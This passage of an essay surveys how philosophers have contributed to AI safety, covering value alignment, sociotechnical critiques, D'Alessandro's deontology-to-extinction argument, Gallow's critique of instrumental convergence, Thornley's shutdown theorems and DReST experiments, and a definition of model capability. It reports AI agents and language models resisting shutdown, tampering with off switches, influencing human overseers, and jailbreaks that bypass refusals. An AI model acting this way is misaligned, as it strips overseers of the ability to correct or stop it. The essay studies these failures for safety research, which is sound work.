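A defender of the simple thesis could reply that it doesn't much matter which values are best until developers can make a system follow any values. Later work gives this reply some support. At the workshop that Valenzuela and Harding describe, Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented an experiment in which a representative sample of about 1,000 people in the US voted on rules for a language model and could propose new ones. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's rules and another on rules its own researchers had written. The two performed equally well, and the public's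 model was slightly less biased on a standard test. The same training method therefore worked with two different sets of values, much as the simple thesis predicts. AI companies have since written much longer value documents for their models.

But both sets of rules went through the same procedure, which is closely related to RLHF, and RLHF depends on its own assumptions about values. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI listed several at the workshop, including that people's preferences are stable and don't depend on context, and that developers can put different people's preferences on one scale and add them up. Someone who believes in rights will object to adding up preferences, whichever rules the company chooses.

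In *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021), Koen Holtman, an independent researcher and systems architect, gives an example of a moral demand that may need a different design. People expect a business owner to treat men and women alike even if one group is more profitable. A designer can meet this demand by leaving the distinction out of the world model the system uses to plan, without changing its reward function. The system will then earn less reward, but it will treat customers as people want it to.

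*The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) disputes Gabriel's diagnosis. It argues that asymmetric information, meaning that one side knows things the other doesn't, causes alignment problems, though wrong values can make them worse. If so, the field would still need people from outside computer science, but it may need economists, who study how to supervise a better-informed agent, more than it needs moral philosophers.

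Neither diagnosis seems to have changed researchers' focus much. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, found that the field still concentrated on the technical side and warned that separating the technical and normative sides obscures how they interact.

### Thought experiments and present systems

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, argued in 2022 that his colleagues should take thought experiments more seriously. In *More Is Different for AI*, he described two approaches to the risks of future AI, which he called Engineering and Philosophy.

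People who take the Engineering approach start with existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or that are minor but likely to grow. People who take the Philosophy approach start with very advanced systems and ask what would go wrong in principle, using thought experiments such as Bostrom's paperclip-making machine.

Engineers and philosophers both worry that systems will pursue the wrong objectives, but for different reasons. The engineers point to Facebook's recommendation system, and the philosophers to conceptual arguments like Bostrom's. They also disagree about which failures will last. An engineer sees self-driving cars' trouble with unfamiliar conditions as a central problem, while a philosopher may expect more data to fix it. The philosopher worries more about tasks for which people could not provide the right data even in principle. According to Steinhardt,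 committed engineers tend to find the philosophers confused and ungrounded, and committed philosophers tend to think that most engineering work is irrelevant to long-term safety.

Steinhardt began mostly on the engineers' side, and he appeals to their own standards by pointing out that past systems changed in kind, not only in degree, as they grew. His next post, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, gives the example of machine learning itself, which had been discussed since the 1950s but became a dominant approach to AI only in the 1980s and 1990s. An engineer who trusts this record should expect future systems to fail in ways that no present system does. Some of those failures might appear too quickly to be studied first. Experiments on today's systems and comparisons with humans can't fully reveal such failures, so Steinhardt wants to use thought experiments as well. He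 also argues that philosophers undervalue data, since well-chosen experiments on current systems can teach a surprising amount about later ones.

One reader objected that all of Steinhardt's examples of sudden change came from engineering, and that none showed philosophers making better predictions. Steinhardt replied that he didn't think either approach was superior. He guessed that most machine learning researchers would rely on data for 95% of a prediction and on philosophy for 5%, and he recommended a split closer to half and half.

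The objection still has force. Later work on safety cases treats unpredictable new abilities as a normal feature of AI, which supports Steinhardt's premise that growth brings surprises, but it doesn't show that thought experiments can identify those surprises in advance. Reward hacking is a slightly more encouraging case, because researchers had described the problem in general terms before the boat in CoastRunners started going round in circles. But they also drew on experience with learning systems, so their description didn't come from philosophy alone.

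Holtman made a different complaint in the comments. He said that researchers worried about catastrophic risk were doing narrow machine learning research rather than broad engineering, and that they treated every safety problem as something a machine learning paper might solve. He thought proper engineering needed many more disciplines.

Holtman explains what he means in his 2021 paper. Software projects often have one team that writes the specification, a precise account of what the computer should do, and another that implements it. The specification team has to talk to everyone the system will affect, including people with opposing interests who may become angry. In machine learning, the reward function is the specification, and researchers usually take it as given. They work on systems that can maximise any reward and compare the results on objective benchmarks. Holtman thinks many of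 them like this arrangement because it keeps them out of politics. He suspects some hope a machine will eventually learn the right reward by itself and spare them the difficult conversations.

Holtman's evidence about their motives is mostly personal experience. He reports that when he encouraged technical experts to join in writing specifications, the vast majority ignored him, argued or changed the subject. But his distinction between the two teams doesn't depend on why people prefer one of them. He defines systems engineering to cover the whole path from specification to implementation, and the system it studies to include every interaction between the machine and society. If he is right, Steinhardt's "Engineering" is only part of engineering, and keeping lawyers and social scientists out of AI safety leaves out part of the engineer's job.

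### Safety outside the model

By 2023, governments were funding AI safety. Britain had just committed £100 million to a taskforce on advanced models and was planning an international summit. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science office, thought the programme being funded was too narrow. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), they observed that large companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach, which also looks at the society around a system, could truly limit the dangers.

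Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, two professors at the University of Edinburgh, made a similar case shortly before the summit in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*. They objected that the British taskforce was recruiting almost entirely technical experts, and cited the history of other technologies. Car designers built seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and women died at much higher rates. The makers of pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, failed to make sure they worked on darker skin, and during the COVID pandemic the devices often missed dangerously low levels.

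These examples show the harm that narrow expertise can do, but they don't quite show a limit of engineering, since engineers can use a better dummy to test whether a seatbelt protects women. Vallor and Luger also raise questions about the summit itself that more testing won't answer. The organisers wanted to prevent "significant harm" and to keep AI in line with "our values and intentions", and Vallor and Luger ask who decides which harms are significant and whose values count.

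A theorem from technical safety research also gives some support for consulting more people. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied an agent that cares about several things but can optimise only some of them, perhaps because the others are hard to measure. They proved that, under mild assumptions, optimising only those eventually produces results that are arbitrarily bad for the agent. Valenzuela and Harding report that Hadfield-Menell suggested at the workshop reading the theorem as being about many people who each care about something different.

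Suppose a news feed has 100 places a day and gives 20 to each of five groups of readers, each of which wants a different subject. The company then optimises the feed for four of the groups because it has no data on the fifth. Places given to the fifth group don't improve the result being measured, so the system gives all 20 to the others. This leaves the fifth group worse off than before the company optimised anything. Some people at the workshop doubted how well the theorem fits real systems, since it assumes that the things people care about are independent. If the other four groups also liked some of the fifth group's stories, the feed would keep those stories.

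Social scientists also have their own ways of finding the harm AI systems cause in use. Data & Society's *AI Governance Policy Brief* (2024) gives the example of audits, which have been important in enforcing civil rights law. In a well-known audit, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent real employers around 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names, which sounded either white or African American. The name significantly changed the chance of a response. The same method would work on a company that uses AI to screen applicants, and it would test the whole hiring process rather than the model alone.

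The best objection to the sociotechnical argument is that one model may be used in thousands of products, and it is much easier to fix the model than to supervise every product. Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes this view. Its supporters favour better testing, safeguards on a model's inputs and outputs, and limits on who can obtain its weights, the numbers that make it work. They argue that acting during training and release reduces the risks of later uses.

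That is true of many risks, such as a model explaining how to make a weapon. It is less true when the danger comes from the setting, as it partly did in the Uber crash that Raji and Dobbe discuss. Casper, in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, denies that safety is a property of a model. He adds that AI companies benefit from treating safety as a matter of technical alignment, because they can then build the solution and profit from it. That is a reason to be suspicious of the companies, but it doesn't make their technical work less useful. Critch (2024), writing from inside the field in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, warns that there is no area of technical research so certain to help humanity that researchers needn't worry about how others will use their work, though they would like to find one.

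Official bodies quickly took up the language of the sociotechnical argument. In January 2023 the US standards agency NIST called AI systems "inherently socio-technical", and the British government wanted its new AI Safety Institute to develop "sociotechnical infrastructure" (both quoted in Chen and Metcalf, *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Data & Society). A US advisory committee recommended that the American institute treat safety as "an expansive field", according to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024). The alignment researchers Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, as well as Kirk-Giannini, co-wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025). These examples show that the argument persuaded people, but they are not evidence that institutions which adopted the approach prevented more harm.

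### Which arguments reach beyond engineering

Irving and Askell make a good case that AI safety needs psychology, but an engineer can accept all of it. Safety engineers already study how operators make mistakes, and Irving and Askell describe their own goal as "engineering rather than science". Theirs is an argument against a field made up only of machine learning researchers. Steinhardt's argument is even easier for an engineer to accept, because he wants more reasoning by thought experiment, which an engineer can do without becoming a philosopher.

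The sociotechnical argument's examples of crash-test dummies and distracted operators are reasons for engineers to look at more of the system. Safety engineering has long included sociotechnical methods, as Data & Society point out. But when Vallor and Luger ask whose values a system should follow, they are asking Gabriel's question, which engineering can't answer. Testing the shopping assistant won't reveal whether it should respect the man's choice or protect his liver, and testing the dosage chatbot couldn't show how many refusals are worth one prevented injury.

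An engineer might still say that philosophers and voters can settle the values and give engineers a list, as governments give safety limits to aircraft builders. Philosophers would then be important to AI safety without being part of the field. But this works only if the simple thesis is roughly true. If a training method restricts the values a system can have, whoever chooses the values needs to be involved when engineers choose the method. The assumptions built into RLHF suggest that such a restriction exists, though Anthropic's experiment with two sets of rules suggests that it may be loose. Neither settles how much training methods restrict values, and whether philosophers can advise the field from outside depends partly on the answer.

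## From 2023: how philosophers have tested plans for safe AI

The Center for AI Safety is a nonprofit that does technical research, founded by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. In 2023 it brought philosophers into the field instead of asking them for advice from outside. Its *About Us* page explains that the field's concepts were "still nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined", and that philosophers are particularly suited to clarifying them.

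The news list in the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* names ten philosophers, and the fellows wrote eighteen papers. They posted drafts online for safety researchers to criticise, and Hendrycks and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini edited a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety. Two of the philosophers on the list later wrote *What Is AI Safety?*, which argues that philosophers belong in the field. Because they had already worked in the field, they have an interest in that conclusion, which is a good reason to look at what the fellows produced.

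D'Alessandro and Kirk‐Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the research areas where they think philosophers can contribute most. Researchers in ethical AI try to give systems human values and moral principles. Those working on scalable oversight look for ways to supervise systems that have become much more capable than their designers. Interpretability researchers try to make the workings of complex models understandable, and corrigibility researchers try to ensure that powerful systems won't resist being changed or shut down.

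### Respectable rules and human extinction

One plan for safe AI is to make the AI moral. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that this plan could go badly wrong even if engineers carried it out perfectly.

He starts by separating morality from safety. A system is morally aligned only if it has rules that can evaluate almost anything it might do, the rules largely guide its behaviour, and they have a good claim to be moral. It is safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger people. An abusive chatbot is safe, though not moral, if it can talk only to a few researchers who ignore its insults. A system that maximises the general good might follow its moral theory faithfully and still sacrifice many human test subjects.

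Deontology looks like a way to get both. Deontologists believe people have duties to do or avoid certain kinds of act, and that these duties don't depend mainly on how good the results are. Many deontological theories include strong rules against harming people. They are popular with ethicists, and logicians have already formalised some of the reasoning, which makes them attractive to engineers.

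The strictest deontological theories forbid killing one innocent person even to save a million. Many philosophers find that hard to accept and prefer moderate deontology, which holds that the reasons against harming someone are much, but not infinitely, stronger than the reasons for benefiting someone. Under this harm-benefit asymmetry, it is wrong to kill one person to save one other, but it may be acceptable to kill one to save a million.

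This sounds like a good principle for a machine. D'Alessandro uses it to construct the following argument:

1. Having a child causes someone to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The benefits a child can expect from being born are not dramatically greater than the harms.
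5. Therefore, having a child is wrong.

Suppose "dramatically greater" means ten times greater, and a child can expect five units of pleasure for every unit of pain. Most people would call that a happy life, but the principle forbids creating it. David Benatar, a philosopher well known for opposing procreation, argues that most lives are very bad. D'Alessandro's version doesn't need that claim, so it is harder to dismiss.

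A system that accepted the conclusion might only refuse to help people have children. Deontologists usually think their rules are agent-relative, meaning that each person must obey them but needn't break them to stop others from breaking them. D'Alessandro agrees that a system with agent-relative rules presumably wouldn't kill everybody to prevent births, but he describes two other ways it could be dangerous.

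The system might expect people to want its help settling other planets or creating vast numbers of digital minds, and it would regard giving that help as a terrible wrong. Some deontologists hold that a person should commit fewer wrongs now if that is the only way to avoid committing a larger number of equally serious wrongs later. On that view, a system that expected to help create 10²³ people would have a reason to disable the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive now.

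The system might also care whether other people follow its rules, since it would be strange to think a rule extremely important and not mind others breaking it. It could then look for permissible ways to stop people having children, and honest persuasion is permissible on almost any moral theory. If it were extraordinarily persuasive, it might need to convince only a few leaders. Humanity would in some sense have chosen to die out, but D'Alessandro still counts this as a catastrophe, just as a suicide under social pressure can be a tragedy.

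Other kinds of deontology have different problems. Some philosophers deny that a larger number of deaths is worse than a smaller one, and a few of them would decide whom to save by tossing a weighted coin. D'Alessandro calculates that in a choice between extinction and losing half the population, this method would leave a one-in-three chance of extinction.

An engineer would probably want to add a rule telling the system to follow its moral theory unless that would kill people. An absolute ban would paralyse the system, just as an infinite penalty would, because, as D'Alessandro points out, nearly every act has some tiny chance of killing someone. If the ban applied only above a threshold, such as a one-in-a-million chance of death, the system could act, but it would have no guidance when every option was above the threshold, as in a choice between a thousand deaths and extinction. A designer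 could tell it to minimise expected deaths in those cases, which solves this example. But philosophers have no generally accepted way of combining absolute prohibitions with risk, and each fix tends to create new problem cases.

Another solution is to weaken the asymmetry. If harms count only double, the happy child's five units of pleasure outweigh two units of weighted pain, and having the child is permissible. D'Alessandro objects that the closer harms and benefits come to equal weight, the less the theory looks like deontology. This objection would matter more to a deontologist than to an engineer whose goal is a safe machine.

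The argument is weaker as a prediction, because it assumes that a system will follow a theory whatever it recommends. Most people who hold these theories would conclude that they had made a mistake if they found that their theory recommended extinction. D'Alessandro accepts this but says that nobody can count on an AI system to have the same common sense. That is plausible for a system that applies explicit rules, but less clear for language models, which presumably pick up a good deal of common sense from the huge amount of human writing they learn from.

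But D'Alessandro doesn't need the prediction to show that good moral behaviour doesn't prove an AI is safe. He still thinks moral training is worthwhile, and he doesn't think safety should always take priority. He thinks it should when a catastrophe is possible, partly because people can usually undo a precaution but not extinction.

Without this argument, an engineer might train a system on a harm-averse theory, test it on ordinary dilemmas about lying and killing, and treat a high score as evidence that it was safe. The system could pass every test, because the danger arises only when it applies the theory to creating people. An engineer who knew the argument would test morality and safety separately and include questions about population. D'Alessandro is doing hazard identification on a moral theory. A careful engineer could have thought of inspecting the theory, but finding this hazard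 took knowledge of the ethics of having children, which philosophers had studied for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Desires drawn at random

By contrast, J. Dmitri Gallow's contribution to the fellowship, *Instrumental Divergence*, weakens one of the main reasons for fearing advanced AI. The paper uses decision theory to test Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different goals will probably all protect themselves, preserve their goals and gather resources.

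Gallow first splits the thesis into two claims: that resources would be useful for an AI system to have, and that they would be worth pursuing. The first might be true even if the second is false. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Only the claim about pursuit predicts what the system will do. Thorstad also separates these claims in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

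Gallow then imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are completely unknown. He calls each way that things could turn out a "world". D(W) is a number for how well world W satisfies Sia's desires, and P_A(W) is the probability of that world if she performs act A. The expected utility of the act is the sum over all worlds:

EU(A) = Σ D(W) × P_A(W)

Sia always chooses the act with the highest expected utility. To draw her desires at random, Gallow makes three assumptions about the numbers D(W). They have the same average. Each is as likely to be above that average by a given amount as below it by that amount. They are also independent, so knowing how much Sia likes one world doesn't help predict how much she likes another.

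It follows that for any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. Suppose her only options are to keep calculating digits of pi or to pause and turn humanity's atoms into something more useful. The chance that she pauses is 50%. Gallow lets her care about how she gets her digits as well as how many, so she may not want to stop calculating.

With three or more options, some acts become more likely than others. If the numbers also follow the same bell curve, Sia is more likely to choose acts whose results are predictable. If one act leads to a single world for certain and another leads to any of four worlds with equal probability, the second act's expected utility is an average of four independent numbers, so it varies only half as much. The predictable act therefore comes out best more often, and also worst more often. In Gallow's example with three acts, Sia's chances of choosing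 them are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

Gallow finds two more biases when Sia makes several decisions in a row. First, she leans towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose ten prizes appear, one per day, and the game ends when she takes one. Each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, so there is a nine in ten chance that she passes up the first. Second, she leans towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her take the first. Keeping them gives her the better of two outcomes and changing them gives her only one, so if all three outcomes have the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.

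Protecting Sia's desires is on Bostrom's list, but Gallow finds no general bias towards the other goals on it. For example, having more choices isn't the same as surviving. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her but offers her the same choice again if she lives. Because roulette can lead to many more choices, she will probably play. New technology might make her future less predictable, which would count against pursuing it.

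Gallow also points out that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either. He concludes that the biases he found give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

A defender of Bostrom could reply that comparing acts in pairs overlooks how many plans share a first step. If nine of Sia's ten possible plans begin with improving her technology, she will probably begin that way, even if she is equally likely to prefer any one plan to any other. The ten prizes work the same way. Replying to comments on his draft, Gallow agreed that appearing in more plans creates a bias toward such an early step. But he added that those plans also leave more to chance, which counts against them, and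 that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. An agent that wants digits of pi should like all the worlds with a trillion digits about equally. On Gallow's assumption, knowing that Sia loves one of these worlds doesn't help us predict whether she would like another that differs only in the colour of a flower. She hardly has a goal in Bostrom's sense, and more resources might well help an agent that had one. Gallow answers that anyone who objects should say how to spread the probabilities instead. This is a fair demand, because any other way of spreading them assumes something about what AI systems will want, which Bostrom hoped to avoid. It also suggests that nobody can learn much about real systems from random desires, since developers train systems for particular tasks.

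Other philosophers have continued the argument. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also uses random desires, but compares whole branches of a decision tree. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises a related argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It argues that knowing how an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about how it will behave with the values it has. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the item Gallow confirmed, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

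An engineer who took Bostrom's thesis as settled would expect every capable system to protect itself and gather resources, whatever its training. Gallow gives her more reason to study what trained systems actually pursue, as he recommends, but she shouldn't drop her precautions. He proves that if Sia has n options, the probability of her choosing any particular one is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. If Sia has three options and one would wipe out humanity, there is at least a 25% chance that she takes it. That result is hardly reassuring, although the guaranteed minimum is tiny for real agents, which have many more options.

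An engineer could have produced most of Gallow's paper. The probability theory isn't advanced, and Turner and colleagues had already presented theorems about power-seeking at a machine learning conference in 2021. Gallow's most philosophical contribution was to distinguish what is useful to have from what is worth pursuing, and to insist on saying exactly what "most goals" means. His paper is stronger evidence that philosophers are useful to AI safety than that only philosophers could do this work.

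### Three theorems about an off switch

If Sia tends to keep her desires, she may not let people shut her down to change them. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise does its job well. He calls this "not so much a philosophical problem as it is an engineering problem". But he thinks decision theorists can help by proving which preferences lead to which behaviour, and that engineers can then work out how to train agents to have the right preferences. When he says that an agent prefers something, he means only that it acts as if it does.

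Thornley imagines an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to make them press it. He proves that the agent will reliably try to prevent the pressing if it prefers to keep running, and will reliably try to cause it if it prefers to shut down, provided that it meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options it has.
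- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to interfere with the button.
- Moving probability between outcomes that it values equally makes no difference to it.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. This is transitivity.
- It prefers a higher chance of getting whatever it prefers.

Most of these conditions seem sensible. An agent that met all six could still be harmless if it had no preference about whether anyone pressed the button, but Thornley's next theorem suggests that a useful agent usually will have one. Besides transitivity and the condition about other options, the theorem assumes completeness, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. If it values X and Y equally, anything better than X must also be better than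 Y.

Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. Its run can be short or long, and in either case it can find from zero to five facts. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. The agent can then value a short run and a long run equally in at most six of the 36 possible pairs. In the rest, it prefers one run to the other, and so has a reason to influence whether the button is pressed.

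Thornley's last theorem proves that a patient agent will sometimes make sacrifices now to prevent or cause a shutdown later. The agent may therefore interfere with the button even though doing so usually takes time and energy. The theorem again assumes completeness, transitivity and the condition about other options, and adds that the agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when someone presses the button. If the agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, it will give up those 50 facts to avoid a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. A more patient agent will sacrifice more. An impatient agent is safer but less useful, since most worthwhile jobs require some patience.

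Thornley doubts that the obvious solution, training the agent to dislike interfering, would be reliable, because engineers can only punish the tricks they think of. An agent that has learned not to block someone's path to the button might still build a decoy button, make threats or hide what it is doing. Its dislike might also be too weak to stop it from interfering when it has an unusually good opportunity.

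An agent that reliably leaves the shutdown button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. Engineers can therefore use the conditions as a list of what to consider dropping, since the theorems don't rule out a solution. Thornley went on to explore what happens if the agent violates the completeness condition.

### An agent with no preference about when it stops

People often have incomplete preferences. Someone might be unable to choose between a career in law and a career in music, and still unable to choose if the law career paid another $100 a year. If she had valued the two careers exactly equally, the extra $100 would have led her to choose law.

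Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent should try to do as well as possible for any given length but have no preference between different lengths, so in practice it chooses between them at random.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) addresses the worry that an agent that chooses at random might resist shutdown half the time. It argues that agents in the real world rarely get to choose exactly when they will stop. They can only change the probabilities, usually by giving something up. An agent that did this would be like a person who freely decides to settle a question by tossing a coin and then pays to bias the coin. The full argument needs further conditions, including that resisting shutdown always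 means giving something up, and Thornley and colleagues admit that it is "somewhat speculative".

For example, suppose a robot will collect 2 coins if it stops early and 8 if it stops late, and the two are equally likely. It can spend one coin to jam its off switch, which makes a late stop 99% likely. An ordinary agent compares the average payoffs, which are 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 coins for leaving the switch alone and 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 7 = 6.94 for jamming it, so it jams the switch. Thornley's agent acts as if it were certain that nothing it does will affect when it stops. It ignores the change in probabilities and adds what it would get from an early stop to what it would get from a late one. Leaving the switch alone scores 2 + 8 = 10 and jamming it scores 1 + 7 = 8, so it leaves the switch alone.

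To train such an agent, Thornley and colleagues invented a reward function, DReST. The agent plays the same small game many times in a series, and the reward shrinks for any length that it has already chosen often. The reward for collecting a coin is:

reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. The number of the current run is i, N is the number of earlier runs of the same length, and k is the number of lengths available. They set the constant λ, which lies between 0 and 1, to 0.9.

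In their main example, the agent moves around a grid for four steps, or for eight if it presses a button that delays shutdown. The most valuable coin it can collect is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long run. If we ignore a small discount for time, the exponent in the first run of a series is 0, so an agent that collects the 2 in a short run gets 1 × 2/2 = 1. If it then makes another short run and collects the 2 again, the exponent is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, and it gets 0.9^0.5 × 2/2, or about 0.95. If it instead presses the button and collects the 3, the exponent is −0.5 and it gets about 1.05. It would get only about 0.35 for collecting a coin worth 1 in that long run, so it still has a reason to do well.

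An agent that chooses the same length twice therefore gets 1.95 in total, while one that tosses a coin each time gets 2.00 on average. Alternating would be better still, but the agent can't do that on purpose because it can't remember its earlier runs. Thornley and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises this reward over a series will choose evenly between the lengths and collect as much as possible in each.

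In the experiment, ten agents learned with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the coin's value. The ordinary agents almost always pressed the button, while the DReST agents pressed it about half the time. On a neutrality scale from 0 (always choosing the same length) to 1 (an even split), the DReST agents scored 0.99 and the ordinary agents 0.20. The DReST agents learned about as quickly and collected 90% of the coin value available for the length they chose, compared with 94% for the ordinary agents.

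Designers of a real system wouldn't know m exactly, so Thornley and colleagues left it out and varied the value of one coin from a hundredth to a hundred times that of the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the coin was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the other, and they think designers could plausibly estimate m at least that closely. But a score of 0.5 can mean choosing one length 89% of the time, so their case depends more on the argument about biased coins.

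### Tests on language models

A table of actions for one small grid is much simpler than a modern AI system. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, tried DReST on neural networks and on a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B.

Cullen and colleagues trained the neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. The DReST networks scored about 0.75 for neutrality, while the ordinary ones scored 0. The DReST networks also collected 11% or 18% more of the available coins than the ordinary ones, depending on the training algorithm. The researchers hadn't expected this, and suspect that acting at random kept the networks from memorising the training grids.

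They described the game to the language model in words and offered it five courses of action. On 1,000 new prompts, the model with ordinary training pressed the button every time. The DReST model pressed it 436 times, and it always took the best coin for the length it had chosen.

They then gave the models 100 prompts in which influencing a human overseer would bring a higher expected reward but reduce human oversight. The ordinary model influenced the overseer 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%. That is a large improvement, but 47% is close to what choosing at random would produce. Leaving the overseer alone offered more reward for any given length, so an agent that reasoned as Thornley hopes would have chosen that every time. The model may have learned only to choose at random when a question looks like the ones in its training.

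A revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* trains two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tests them in situations unlike the training games, where they can pay to influence when they shut down. Cullen and colleagues report that Qwen's average probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 after DReST training, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts for both models. Afterwards, it was the most likely choice on 1% of prompts for Qwen and none for Llama.

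This is better evidence, because a habit of choosing at random would not by itself explain why the models now usually choose not to interfere. But they still tamper with the off switch a quarter of the time, which no safety engineer would accept. The models were also small and were answering written questions. Nobody has yet shown that DReST works on a capable agent that could actually copy itself to another server.

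Teaching an agent to be neutral may also turn out to be as hard as giving it the right goals, which would make neutrality a poor backup. Thornley thinks it should be easier, because neutrality is a simple idea and anyone can see how long an agent ran. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the more modest claim that neutrality removes one source of resistance to shutdown, the preference for longer histories.

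Without Thornley's theorems, engineers would probably have kept penalizing each trick for avoiding shutdown as they discovered it. They would have had little reason to train an agent to choose at random how long to run. Such an agent does worse by the usual measure because it leaves the more valuable coin behind in half its runs.

It is less clear whether an engineer could have come up with the idea. AI researchers had posed the shutdown problem and proved some narrower theorems in 2015, and the economist Robert Aumann had studied incomplete preferences in 1962, so the parts were available to anyone who read both literatures. Thornley, a decision theorist, put them together. He then needed colleagues who could train models, and together they published the first experiments in a machine learning journal. Engineers have noticed his work, and *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing whether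 current models resist shutdown, cites three of his papers. Thornley stayed involved in the engineering because turning "no preference" into a reward meant deciding what it means for a machine to have no preference.

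## From 2023: how philosophers have defined what safety researchers measure

Researchers who test existing models need definitions as much as Thornley did. A company might want to know whether its model can help someone make a weapon, whether it believes what it tells users, and whether it deceives them. A test only produces outputs or internal numbers. To answer its questions from these, the company needs a definition of "can", "believes" or "deceives" that suits the conclusion it wants to draw.

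In *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP*, Gautam (2026) observes that language processing researchers regularly use words like "bias" and "reasoning" without defining them. Each subfield builds its datasets and scores on a shared understanding of its words. This causes problems only when someone draws a conclusion that the shared understanding doesn't support.

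Philosophers have long argued about abilities, beliefs and lies, and from 2023 several adapted that work for people who test language models.

### What a model can do

Suppose a company asks its model 100 questions about making a dangerous chemical. The model refuses 90 of them and answers 9 of the other 10 correctly, so it scores 9%. An evaluator who treats the score as a measure of ability will conclude that the model knows little chemistry. Then someone finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals. With the jailbreak, the model answers 80 of the questions and gets 72 right. It hasn't learned any chemistry, and both times it got nine in ten of its attempts right.

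In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, which they began during the Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship, Harding and Sharadin (2024) offer a definition that fits cases like this. They start from an idea philosophers have discussed since the early twentieth century, that being able to do something means succeeding if you try. They say a model has a capability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. The conditions include the wording of the prompt and how software splits text into pieces for the model.

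On this definition, the model could answer the chemistry questions all along, and its 9% score mostly shows that it seldom tried. Harding and Sharadin think RLHF, the training method that uses human ratings, usually changes how often a model tries to do harmful things but not how well it does them when it tries. That would explain why jailbreaks and a little further training can undo its effects so easily.

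Harding and Sharadin use "trying" to mean only that aiming at the task is the best explanation of the model's output. They test this by changing the input, both in ways that matter to the task and in ways that don't. In one of their examples, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever he asks, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers 57, which happens to be correct. If it were adding, its answer would change when the user replaced 23 with 24, and would stay the same when he wrote "plus" instead of "+". But the model would presumably answer 57 to everything, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

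An evaluator using this method excludes outputs that aren't attempts and checks how often the rest succeed. This can lower a score as well as raise it. Researchers who tested GPT-4's causal reasoning found that it had largely memorised a standard set of questions, and repeating a memorised answer isn't an attempt to reason. The method also implies that comparing two models on the same prompt can be unfair, because each should get the prompt that works best for it.

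A model can also score badly because of how a test is scored. Harding and Sharadin mention a test on which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at programming after an update. The model had only changed how it formatted its code, and the scoring rule couldn't process the new format.

Their definition has trouble with a model that never tries. If training worked so well that no prompt could make a model attempt hate speech, most people would say it had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest adding a requirement that the model have some action practically open to it that would lead to success.

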